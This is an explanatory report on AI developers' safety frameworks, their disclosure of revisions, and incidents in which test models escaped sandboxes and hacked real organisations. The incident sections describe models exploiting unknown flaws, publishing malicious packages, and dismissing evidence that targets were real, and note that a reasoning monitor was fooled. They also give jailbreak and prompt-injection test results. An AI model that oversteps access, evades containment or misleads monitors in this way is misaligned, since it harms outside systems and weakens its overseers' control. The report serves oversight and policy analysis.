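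Monitoring and the alignment test mainly guard against the model itself, while encryption guards against someone who copies the stored files. Encryption does much less against an intruder who controls a machine that has already decrypted the weights to run the model. OpenAI does not say in its overview who holds the keys, what it has isolated from what, or which attackers the measures are meant to stop, so a rival could adopt "checkpoint encryption" and end up with much weaker protection than OpenAI's.

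Meta gives even less detail. Its report on Muse Spark 1.1 is more than 100 pages long and includes success rates for several kinds of attack on the model, but the section on security practices is only two sentences. They describe a "multi-pronged, lifecycle-driven framework" against tampering and theft, and mention the "pillars" in Meta's April report. The wording resembles the European Union's code of practice, which also refers to systemic risks and the model lifecycle, so Meta may have had regulators in mind more than rivals.

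Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, also describes plans to research unconventional ways to stop the best-resourced attackers. Anthropic intends to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders. These plans are more specific than Meta's two sentences, but they mostly concern unfinished work.

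To check any of these claims, an outsider would need access to the company's systems, staff and logs. Companies have good reason to refuse, because a full description of their defences would help a thief. A lack of reported thefts is weak evidence for the claims, since a company may not notice a theft or choose not to announce it.

Independent audits could help, but developers have promised to make little about them public. Before 2026, Anthropic's policy called for plans to audit its security programme, including independent tests by well-known experts. The findings were to go to the company's management. Zhu found that the 2026 revision removed this commitment from the policy, and that a separate compliance document kept it only as a general statement that Anthropic regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed. Anthropic's published account of the revision did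 not mention the move.

Outsiders can at least check promises about the frameworks themselves, though even a simple one can be hard to check with confidence. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Zhu's collection has no edition of the Preparedness Framework later than April 2025, but it includes a separate governance framework that OpenAI published in May 2026. OpenAI may have made the update there, or after Zhu finished collecting.

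### Anthropic's 2026 revision

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced much of the policy that had started the spread of these frameworks. Earlier versions implied that Anthropic would stop developing or deploying models if it could not keep their risks acceptable. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. RAND's level 4, which the old policy treated as a future requirement, is now only a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic also dropped a promise to delete a model's weights if it could not secure them adequately.

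Anthropic kept the protections already in place and the official responsible for the policy. It added Risk Reports, due every three to six months, and a public roadmap of safety goals that it calls ambitious but not binding. Outside experts must review a Risk Report only if it covers a model that has passed a very high capability threshold and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

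Anthropic gave a mixed account of its influence. It counted rivals' frameworks and classifiers among its successes, but named no company that had matched its protection of weights. It had hoped that when a model passed a danger threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but could not show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

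Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, defended it as an improvement rather than a reluctant retreat. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, and he had felt enormous pressure to conclude that models had not. He did not think this pressure had led the company to make unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove it. He also argued that goals motivate people best when they are reachable, much as a runner will do better trying to beat a personal record than chasing the world record.

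Karnofsky hoped that other companies would adopt similar policies. On this view, little would be lost if they gave up their promises to pause, since none of them would have paused alone for long. Companies could instead compete over the quality of their Risk Reports and roadmaps, which outsiders can compare.

GovAI put more weight on the old promise's effect on Anthropic's reputation. If Anthropic had broken its promise to pause and released a dangerous model, it would have faced intense scrutiny. Admitting to unacceptable risk in a Risk Report but justifying the release will probably cause less alarm. GovAI also argued that if no company can safely slow down alone, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation. Anthropic could also have made promises that were easier to keep, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals. Instead, it sets its own goals and largely judges its own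 progress.

Still, GovAI became more favourable to the revision after studying it, particularly because of the Risk Reports and the roadmap. It was also less worried than others about the lost promise, since it had already thought a pause unlikely and the old policy had an escape clause in a footnote. If GovAI and Karnofsky are right about what Anthropic would have done, the promise to pause was useful mainly because breaking it would have been embarrassing. Dropping the promise is then still a loss, but a smaller one than losing a pause that would have happened.

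Anthropic has since revised the policy four more times. By version 3.4, the company had added that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer, even in situations the policy does not cover. The addition restores some of the policy's earlier wording without restoring any of the obligation.

### How much of a revision do developers disclose?

To copy a framework or hold its developer to it, people need to know what changed in the latest version. Zhu measured how often developers' own accounts of their changes provide this information. Seven of the twelve developers had published at least two labelled versions. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, trigger, strength or consequences, who had to carry it out, or what the company would disclose.

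Zhu then checked whether readers could tell from the changelog or announcement for each revision which commitments had changed and in which direction. Meta disclosed that a "high" risk rating now meant "Deploy with mitigations" instead of "Do not release". Microsoft disclosed its change only partly. It had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and changed this to every twelve, but its changelog mentioned only "adjusting" the schedule. OpenAI gave no indication that it had weakened a commitment to enable outside research and government access to its models.

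Eight of the pairs had some account of the changes, and those pairs contained 392 material changes. The accounts fully identified 140, partly identified 134 and missed 118. Zhu's strict standard counts partial mentions as failures, so 64% of the changes ((134 + 118) / 392) were not properly disclosed. The lenient standard counts only omissions, which gives 30% (118 / 392). The rates for changes to security commitments were slightly lower, at 55% and 24%, but there were only 29 such changes.

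The figures depend on how finely one divides a document. One changelog entry may cover ten small commitments in general terms without identifying most of them. When Zhu counted whole sections instead, the strict rate fell to 49%.

When Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its safety framework, it explained at length why it had loosened its promises but did not fully identify 58 of the 86 material changes. It did not mention, for example, that it had ended a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic is the only developer that publishes marked-up copies showing every edit. It has done so for five of its eight revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest.

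Some developers changed a framework without giving it a new version number. In March 2025, Meta replaced the file of its first framework, version 1.1, with a narrower one under the same number. The original covered models that would match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones, and the new text left out models that would only match them.

Zhu relied heavily on AI for the coding. A Claude model helped with the first pass, then coded all 710 rows three more times. New instances of the model re-coded the 249 disputed rows without seeing Zhu's decisions, and two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 rows. Zhu settled the disagreements, but no other person coded any rows independently. The models agreed well on whether a change was material, but much less on how fully a company had announced it. Their reliability score on the second question was about 0.6 for the sample, below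 the usual minimum of 0.667 for tentative conclusions.

The lenient figure is less stable than the strict one. It fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined the disputed rows; the strict figure had been 67% before then. Anthropic, which makes Claude, also wrote the policies that account for 165 of the 392 changes, so it would be useful for people or another company's models to repeat the work. Zhu has published the coding sheets and documents needed to do so.

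### Does weakening spread too?

Across all twelve pairs, 230 of 306 changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Developers also added 173 new commitments. When these are counted, those 230 changes make up about 48% of all material changes, though a new commitment may be less important than the one it replaced.

Companies were also less clear about weakenings. They failed to fully identify 70% of them, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu notes that this fits the theory of decoupling, though it doesn't show that anyone meant to hide the changes. On the lenient standard the difference almost disappears (33% and 30%), which suggests that companies usually mentioned weakenings in some form but were less clear about what had changed.

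Zhu's counts are a rough test of GovAI's fear that other companies would use Anthropic's 2026 revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The table omits small revisions that Zhu excluded from the main comparison.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 47 | 10 | 22 |
| xAI, second draft, February 2025 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
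| OpenAI, April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| xAI, August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| xAI, December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Microsoft, early February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Anthropic, 24 February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| Meta, April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| xAI, June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 |
| Naver, July 2026 | 11 | 4 | 9 |

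About 74% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them in the six revisions that other companies made before Anthropic's version 3.0, compared with 58% in the four they made afterwards. DeepMind strengthened more commitments than it weakened. So there is no sign, at least by July, that companies generally rushed to follow Anthropic in weakening their commitments. But these counts give a trivial change the same weight as the loss of a promise to pause, and it is too early to be sure. Karnofsky had begun pushing for Anthropic's revision a year before it appeared, so a rival that started work in February 2026 might not have finished yet.

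It is hard to identify the cause of a change like Meta's new rule on high-risk models. Meta relaxed the rule six weeks after Anthropic's revision and three weeks before the date of its own report on Muse Spark, a model that reached the high-risk threshold when tested without safeguards. Meta may have been imitating Anthropic, but it also had its own reason to make clear that it could release such a model once it had added safeguards.

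There is better evidence that one kind of loophole spread. METR originally suggested that a developer might keep going despite the risks if its competitors would not stop. Anthropic's first policy allowed for this only in an "extreme emergency". According to GovAI, the second version of Anthropic's policy, in October 2024, was broader, and Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent ones. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. That September, DeepMind added a provision that it could consider how much its model increased the risk already posed by competitors' models.

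This order would be expected if the clause had spread from Anthropic, but the companies also faced the same competition and could have read the same METR proposal. Anthropic may have followed DeepMind on protection against the strongest attackers. By September 2025 DeepMind was saying that the whole field would have to adopt level 4 security, five months before Anthropic made level 4 a recommendation for the industry.

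Clauses like these could spread weaker protection even if no developer imitates another. If one developer releases a dangerous model with poor safeguards, a second developer's framework may allow it to lower its own, which gives a third a reason to do the same. DeepMind's framework has a similar clause for model weights, under which DeepMind can accept a lower level of security than the framework recommends if other developers apply that level to similar models.

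Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's protection if it has strong evidence that the protection is much better than its own and would cost no more to adopt. GovAI wants other companies to make the same promise. Such evidence would be hard to get for model weights, because a developer can seldom see how well a rival protects its weights.

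## Do developers follow one another in reporting incidents and restricting releases?

Developers can immediately see when a rival admits a failure or keeps a new model off the market, but not how it protects its weights. In July 2026, OpenAI admitted that models it was testing had broken into another company's systems. Within nine weeks, Anthropic, Meta and Google had confirmed similar incidents. Anthropic had set a different example in April, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model was so good at hacking.

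### How the incidents became public

Developers measure a new model's hacking ability by giving it exercises in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with some of the model's usual safeguards turned off. In these incidents, the models reached the internet and attacked real systems.

On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know whose model was behind the agent. OpenAI identified itself as the developer on 21 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its own monitoring had raised an alert two days earlier. By then Hugging Face had stopped the attack and the FBI had received a report of it, according to Herald Business' *OpenAI's AI models hacked external sites for a week before anyone noticed*, which summarises Reuters. OpenAI's admission was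 only partly voluntary, because it could hardly count on staying anonymous.

Anthropic had more freedom to keep quiet. It searched its test records and found that Claude models had broken into three organisations during tests built by the security firm Irregular. The two victims Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic still published its findings, though by then Irregular and the two victims also knew about the break-ins, and any of them might have made them public.

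On 4 August, OpenAI announced two more incidents, one at Irregular and the other at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which published its own account the same day. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI counted 19 attempts to compromise real people and organisations, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Incident | When the developer knew | When it became public | Who published first |
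|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 20 July | 16–21 July | Hugging Face, without naming OpenAI |
| Anthropic, tests by Irregular | 24 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, tests by Irregular | 29 July | 4 August | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, tests by AISI | 3 August | 4 August | OpenAI and AISI, on the same day |
| Meta, tests by Irregular | Late July | 5 August | The Information |
| Google, tests by Irregular | Late July | 18 September | The Wall Street Journal |

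Meta and Google publicly acknowledged their incidents only after journalists had learned of them. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cited unnamed sources, and Meta confirmed the story later that day. Google had told the three affected companies and the federal authorities, but said nothing in public for about seven weeks, until The Wall Street Journal contacted it. According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL's Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report*, Google did not think the incidents required public disclosure, because its Gemini model had done no harm and had stopped each time it identified the target as real.

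### Did one disclosure lead to the next?

In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic said that it had begun its search in response to OpenAI's disclosure, praised OpenAI for publishing and urged other developers to check their own records. Developers rarely credit a competitor this explicitly. But OpenAI's disclosure alerted Anthropic to the problem more than it showed how to search for it. Anthropic decided for itself to review 141,006 old test runs, and then followed OpenAI's example by publishing what it found.

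Anthropic told Irregular, the developers' shared supplier, about the problem on 27 July. Two days later Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had been involved in a similar incident, and by the end of the month it had told Google as well. OpenAI's first admission had thus led, through Anthropic and Irregular, to the discovery of another incident involving OpenAI's models.

Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argued that the supposed string of breakouts was largely one problem at one supplier. This is true of the tests at Irregular, where a misconfiguration left internet access open, but not of two other incidents. The Hugging Face attack began in a test that OpenAI ran itself, and the models found a previously unknown flaw to get online. The other incident occurred at AISI, which had deliberately given the models internet access and discovered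 the problem through its own monitoring.

The common supplier explains why four companies had the same kind of failure and learned of it within a few days of one another, but it does not explain why Anthropic published in six days and Google waited seven weeks.

Government pressure doesn't explain the difference well either. Pardesi and Dey (2026), in *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company*, reported that several Republican state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve its documents about the Hugging Face attack. The White House had also invited OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google to discuss a voluntary framework for cybersecurity testing. Google faced some of the same pressure as the others but kept quiet.

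Imitation therefore explains Anthropic's disclosure well, but not Meta's and Google's, which came after journalists had the story. OpenAI's second disclosure is harder to classify because AISI was about to report one of the two incidents and Anthropic had already disclosed the problem at Irregular, so OpenAI had little to gain by hiding its own part in it.

### Why a later admission costs less

The first company to admit a failure reveals both that it failed and that such failures happen. By the time a third or fourth company admits one, people already suspect that it has had a similar failure.

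Admitting an incident may harm a developer's reputation less after others have done so. Suppose, for illustration, that the public initially thinks each developer has a 10% chance of having had an incident. The first developer to admit one raises the public's estimate for itself to 100%, an increase of 90 percentage points. After several admissions, the public might put the chance at 80% for each developer that is still silent, so the next to admit an incident raises its estimate by only 20 points. If the harm to a developer's reputation is proportional to this increase, the later admission does less than a quarter of the damage.

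Suppose also that a company loses 30 more points if a journalist exposes an incident it hid than if it admits the incident, because being exposed makes it look secretive.

| Points lost, invented | First developer | Later developer |
|---|---|---|
| If it admits the incident | 90 | 20 |
| If it hides the incident and a journalist finds out | 120 | 50 |
| Chance of exposure above which admitting is better | 75% | 40% |

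The last row is the harm to a developer from admitting an incident divided by the harm from having it exposed. A later developer has reason to come forward even when the risk of exposure is much lower, but it will still keep quiet if it thinks a leak is unlikely. Google may have reasoned this way, though its stated reason was that the incidents were harmless.

Companies that report later can also compare their incidents with earlier ones. Anthropic said its incidents differed from OpenAI's in several ways: it had found them itself, its models had used an open connection rather than a new flaw, the failure seemed closer to an operational mistake than to bad behaviour by the models, and its newest model had stopped once it identified the target as real. Meta said its model had behaved much like other companies' models, and Irregular called the incident the "exact same" issue that Anthropic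 had disclosed. Willison (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, also presented the incident as a familiar story.

Some of these comparisons were too generous. Anthropic said in a follow-up assessment that it had relied too heavily on its models' written statements that they believed they were in a simulation. It now thought the models had dismissed evidence that the targets were real and had pursued their task recklessly. When Anthropic reran its newest model from points in the original record, the model usually continued the attack, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Google made a similar argument in September, saying that Gemini's decision to stop showed it had acted appropriately. According to RMF24's *Google ujawnia. Jego sztuczna inteligencja włamała się do trzech obcych systemów*, Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety group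 Nightingale Collective, thought Google had ruled out a more serious problem too quickly.

A company that admits an incident late can still face scrutiny. Two days after Meta's admission, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) sent the company a letter questioning its containment of models and its rules for approving tests with reduced safeguards. Companies that disclose a lot can also look worse than those that disclose little. In early August, a public tally called Felony Bench listed seven incidents each for OpenAI and Anthropic and one for Meta, according to StartupCafe's *Un model de inteligență artificială chinezesc a scăpat dintr-un mediu de testare*. Google had not yet disclosed its three incidents. The European Commission later questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that had published most.

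### What changed in testing

Irregular cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new way to contain them, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). This change reached several developers at once without any of them copying another. Irregular is also writing a public guide to running such tests safely, which could spread its methods to companies that are not its clients. AISI began building controls on when models can go online, along with monitoring that can block an attack as it happens.

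In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw a model getting online without permission, but the people who handled a related security incident in July did not know how serious the problem was. For any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning in all training and testing that involves tools. When staff receive one of the most severe alerts, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI also put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error.

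Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it began its search. In August, while gathering records for METR, it discovered that the search had missed some records and found a fourth incident in them. It then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. It also set requirements that outside testers must meet before running unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

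OpenAI and Anthropic both turned to METR for an independent investigation. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 July that it was working with METR and another research group, Redwood Research, and Anthropic said the next day that it was talking to METR. METR already worked with developers on safety, so it was an obvious choice for both companies, and Anthropic probably did not get the idea from an announcement made only a day earlier.

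The two companies' other changes also look alike, but each company was responding to its own failure. There is some evidence that the new defences would help. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. Anthropic found that its new monitors for blocking attacks in progress reliably caught the behaviour seen in its incidents. But another monitor, which reviews models' reasoning afterwards, missed the case involving Mythos 5 because it accepted the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated.

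Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reported that developers and security firms were still debating in late August whether to give these tests internet access. A test without internet access is safer but a less realistic measure of what a model could do for an attacker.

### Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model was too good at hacking for a general release. Anthropic created Project Glasswing to let selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) named Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase among the participants, and Daily Caller News Foundation's *Powerful AI Model Broke Out Of Its Digital Cage* put the number of companies at about 40.

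In an example from Anthropic's system card, Anthropic told Mythos Preview to try to escape from a sandbox, and the model got online with a "moderately sophisticated" exploit, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026). The incidents revealed in July are mixed evidence for Anthropic's warning. Mythos 5, a later model, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, but Anthropic said the model had not found or exploited any complex flaws. OpenAI's models did find previously unknown flaws and used them against Hugging Face, so by July at least one developer had models with the kind of ability Anthropic had warned about.

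Restricting a model can also be good marketing, because calling it too dangerous to sell tells customers how powerful it is. Glasswing also gave some very large potential customers access to the model. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* raised the suspicion that Anthropic's disclosure in July was marketing too. The harm that Mythos 5 and OpenAI's models later did suggests that the warning was more than publicity. Anthropic also gave up wider sales, but only until June, when it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards.

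### Which access programme came first?

At least two programmes gave vetted users special access to AI for security work before Anthropic's Glasswing. In April 2025, Google offered an experimental security model, Sec-Gemini v1, to selected organisations for research. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, two months before Glasswing. Glasswing cannot have inspired either programme, but Anthropic may have learned from both.

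The programmes also restricted different things. OpenAI's gave vetted users fuller use of the hacking abilities of models that ordinary customers could already buy, while Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from ordinary customers altogether. According to Pan, in *Criminal Hackers Used AI to Find, Weaponize Software Flaw, Google Says*, OpenAI had moved closer to Anthropic's approach by May, when it offered a special cybersecurity version of ChatGPT only to people who defend critical infrastructure. This is the best candidate for imitation of Glasswing, but OpenAI could also have been extending its own programme. Its choice of users is weak evidence of imitation, since defenders of critical infrastructure are an obvious group to favour.

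Google was a member of Glasswing, so it could benefit from the programme without copying it and could see how a competitor ran it.

Government pressure probably explains more of what happened later. In May, the US Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, though Fortune (2026) noted that the announcement later disappeared from the department's website. The announcement came too late to have caused Glasswing. In June, however, the government cut off access to Fable 5, and about two weeks later OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 in a limited preview. OpenAI had just seen the government act against a rival's launch, so it had good reason to start cautiously, whatever it thought of Glasswing. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it believed in broad access and planned a general release. The system card for that release came 13 days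 after the preview began.

OpenAI did not restrict its models more tightly as they became more dangerous. It released GPT-5.5 in April, a few weeks after Anthropic had held back Mythos. AISI had found a way around all of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not verify the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 "High" for hacking ability and gave it a short preview. In September it released GPT-6 Astra broadly, despite its higher "Critical" rating, relying on stronger safeguards and on monitoring Astra whenever customers used it with tools. If OpenAI had adopted Anthropic's practice of holding back models that are very good at hacking, it would have had the most reason to hold back Astra.

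## How do buyers, outside testers and laws change the incentives?

A developer that adopts a security practice voluntarily can drop it. Customers, outside testers, regulators and courts can discourage that, but they have access to different information. Customers see the product and whatever its developer publishes, testers see how the product behaves under attack, and regulators and courts can demand internal records.

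### What customers ask for

A company that wants to buy an AI agent can test it with attacks first, ask the supplier for test results or write a security requirement into the contract. There is little public evidence that buyers use robustness figures in these ways. VentureBeat told buyers to demand an attack success rate for each kind of product, but its advice doesn't show that they do. Most contracts are private, so some large customers may be stricter than the public record suggests.

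The US government buys enough to influence every American developer. Its General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for federal agencies, runs a platform called USAi that helps them adopt AI. CAISI has agreed to support the platform's evaluations. According to Executive Gov, CAISI will contribute ways to measure how AI systems handle security, guidelines for assessing them before deployment, and tools for checking them afterwards. If agencies chose suppliers using these measurements, any developer that wanted federal business would have to do well on the same tests. But the announced work does not set a score that suppliers must reach.

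Among people who use open-weight models, demand for safety information seems weak. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) counted the safety-related words in the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in those counts. The developer's identity mattered much more, and Meta and Google wrote more about safety than Alibaba's Qwen team. Word counts are a crude measure, since documentation can mention security repeatedly without reporting a test. The models are also free to download, and a paying customer, such as a bank buying an agent, may demand more safety information.

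Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025. CAISI found that the models were unusually easy to hijack, but it published that finding only at the end of the period, so most users could not have known. They adopted the models without waiting for such a test.

### Government tests that name the models

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents based on leading American models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

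CAISI's reports do not always cover prompt injection. Its December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gave results for capability and censorship but none for hijacking. NIST reported that CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tested the newer Kimi K3 in July 2026 and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a hijacking test in which the agent works in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar events and documents. CAISI paired each of four malicious goals with each of these three hiding places and picked the best of 31 public attacks for each pair. It chose the attacks on one set of scenarios and measured them on another, so that lucky results would not inflate the final rate. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated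 attacker that searched for attacks suited to each model, but tested only one malicious goal and one hiding place this way. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American ones.

Z.ai had published no results of its own on agent security, so a fairly good result had gone unreported. An outside test can also expose selective reporting. DeepSeek's report on V4 showed the model competing with the best American models on a range of benchmarks. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and NIST reported that V4 did worse on some that DeepSeek's report had left out. These benchmarks measured capability, but a developer can be just as selective in reporting robustness.

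CAISI's comparisons favour American developers in one respect. For the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers, without any filters the developers might add to their hosted services. It tested the security of the American models with the safeguards ordinary customers get. The results are useful to a company deciding whether to run an open-weight model itself, but they are a less fair comparison of the developers' hosted products.

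The tests also have a political purpose. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models, and the commerce secretary presented the DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates". These reports use American models mainly for comparison, so they put little pressure on American developers to improve.

Chinese developers may have responded to CAISI's criticism. GLM-5.2 resisted the public attacks, and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash resisted every fixed attack in Reflection's later tests. But these companies also want to sell agents and can read public research, so the better results are only weak evidence that CAISI caused them.

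### Ratings of developers

Rating organisations can embarrass a company but usually cannot force it to act. No developer scored higher than C+ in the Future of Life Institute's winter 2025 index, and after the same publicity, Meta's score rose while xAI's fell.

The best evidence that a rating changed developers' conduct comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford University researchers helped to create. It scores companies out of 100 for what they disclose about their models. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024. Much of the increase came from information that developers gave the researchers to publish during the second round. On average, each developer disclosed something new on about 17 of the 100 points.

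The average score fell to about 40 in the 2025 edition, in which IBM scored 95 and xAI scored 14. The researchers had changed many of the criteria, so part of the fall may reflect a harder test. Zhu describes the trend as a decline after an initial improvement.

A rating of disclosure can be a poor guide to security. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) used three language models to judge whether each developer's public documents covered a topic in detail, superficially or not at all. Results on jailbreaks, adversarial robustness and red-teaming made up 7% of the total score, and a developer could earn those points by reporting in detail that 90% of attacks had succeeded. xAI scored about 80%, roughly level with Anthropic, although Stanford's index had put xAI at the bottom. A company that wants a better rating may therefore be able to choose an index that is easier to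 score well on.

Gray Swan's new tracker avoids this problem by ranking models on test results. Gray Swan's chief scientist, Zico Kolter, hopes it will start a "race to the top" and thinks it will help companies that host open-weight models themselves, according to iAfrica. The company launched the tracker in December 2026, too recently for developers to have trained new models in response.

### What an auditor could confirm

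Customers and outside testers still cannot see how a developer protects its weights. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed that independent auditors use confidential information to check developers' safety and security claims. Auditors would interview staff and examine models, training processes, governance records and the use of computing power. They would assess the whole company, including models it uses only internally, because a thief can steal unreleased weights.

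Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, which indicate how much confidence readers should have in an audit, not how secure the company is. A level 1 audit, the best that AI companies now get, relies heavily on what the company provides and mainly covers a particular system. At level 2, auditors see more, depend less on the company's word and consider the organisation as a whole. At level 4, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier developers generally and level 2 soon for the most advanced, but say levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

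Audits could make voluntary disclosure more reliable by checking companies' claims and revealing which tests they have run. In the earlier example of four developers, D withheld its 40% attack success rate, and buyers could not tell it apart from companies that had never tested their models. If auditors reported which companies had run the test, buyers would know that D was withholding a result and would assume the worst, even if the auditors did not publish D's rate. Auditors could also confirm that a company's protection of its model weights met a stated standard without revealing details that might help a thief.

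An audit can become misleading within weeks if the developer changes its model or the software around it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and findings to expire automatically when those conditions change. Major releases and serious incidents would trigger new reviews.

The auditors would also need some independence from the companies they assess, or their approval could become as unreliable as TRUSTe's seals. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies, with the power to revoke accreditation.

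Several of the authors work for organisations that already assess AI developers, including METR and Transluce, and could benefit if audits became common. Voluntary audits would not solve the adoption problem that Adler, another author, described, because companies with poor security have the most reason to refuse them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits when they buy AI, especially for uses such as health and defence. They also suggest that governments require developers to carry explicit insurance against AI risks, which would give insurers that have to pay for break-ins a reason to check developers' security first.

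### How laws turn common practice into duty

The European Union and California have turned parts of the voluntary safety framework into law. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the safety and security chapter of its Code of Practice sets out one way to meet them. Developers that decline to sign the code must still meet the duties. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers Of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* and National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describe its main requirements.

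| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Security | State which attackers the protections should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders, and meet that goal | Describe how the company protects unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders |
| Documents | Give the framework and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office; publish summaries where needed to assess or reduce serious risks | Publish the framework, plus a report with each new model |
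| What a developer may leave out of public versions | Details that would weaken protections, and sensitive commercial information | Trade secrets and details that would harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
| Revisions | Give each update to the AI Office | Publish material changes with a justification within 30 days |
| Incidents | Report serious ones to the AI Office, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Report critical ones to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
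| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

A Californian developer that redacts a document must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why, and must keep the unredacted version for five years. The state could check whether the redactions were justified, but competitors and customers could not.

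SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with their own frameworks, but it does not specify how well they must protect their weights. This makes once-voluntary promises enforceable, which also gives developers a reason to promise less. A developer can still legally weaken a commitment if it publishes the new version with a justification. Zhu points out that a justification can explain why a framework changed without identifying each change, and that neither the Californian nor the European rules require a list of changes.

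Laws can also spread a practice from the companies that already use it to the rest. Under SB 53, a large developer must explain in its framework how it approaches national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". Once most companies monitor their models' tool use during testing, for example, a large developer might have to explain how it approaches that practice, though it could still explain why it does something else. The EU code puts more direct pressure on signatories because it lists security measures itself, and a signatory that departs from them has to show that its alternative meets the same goal.

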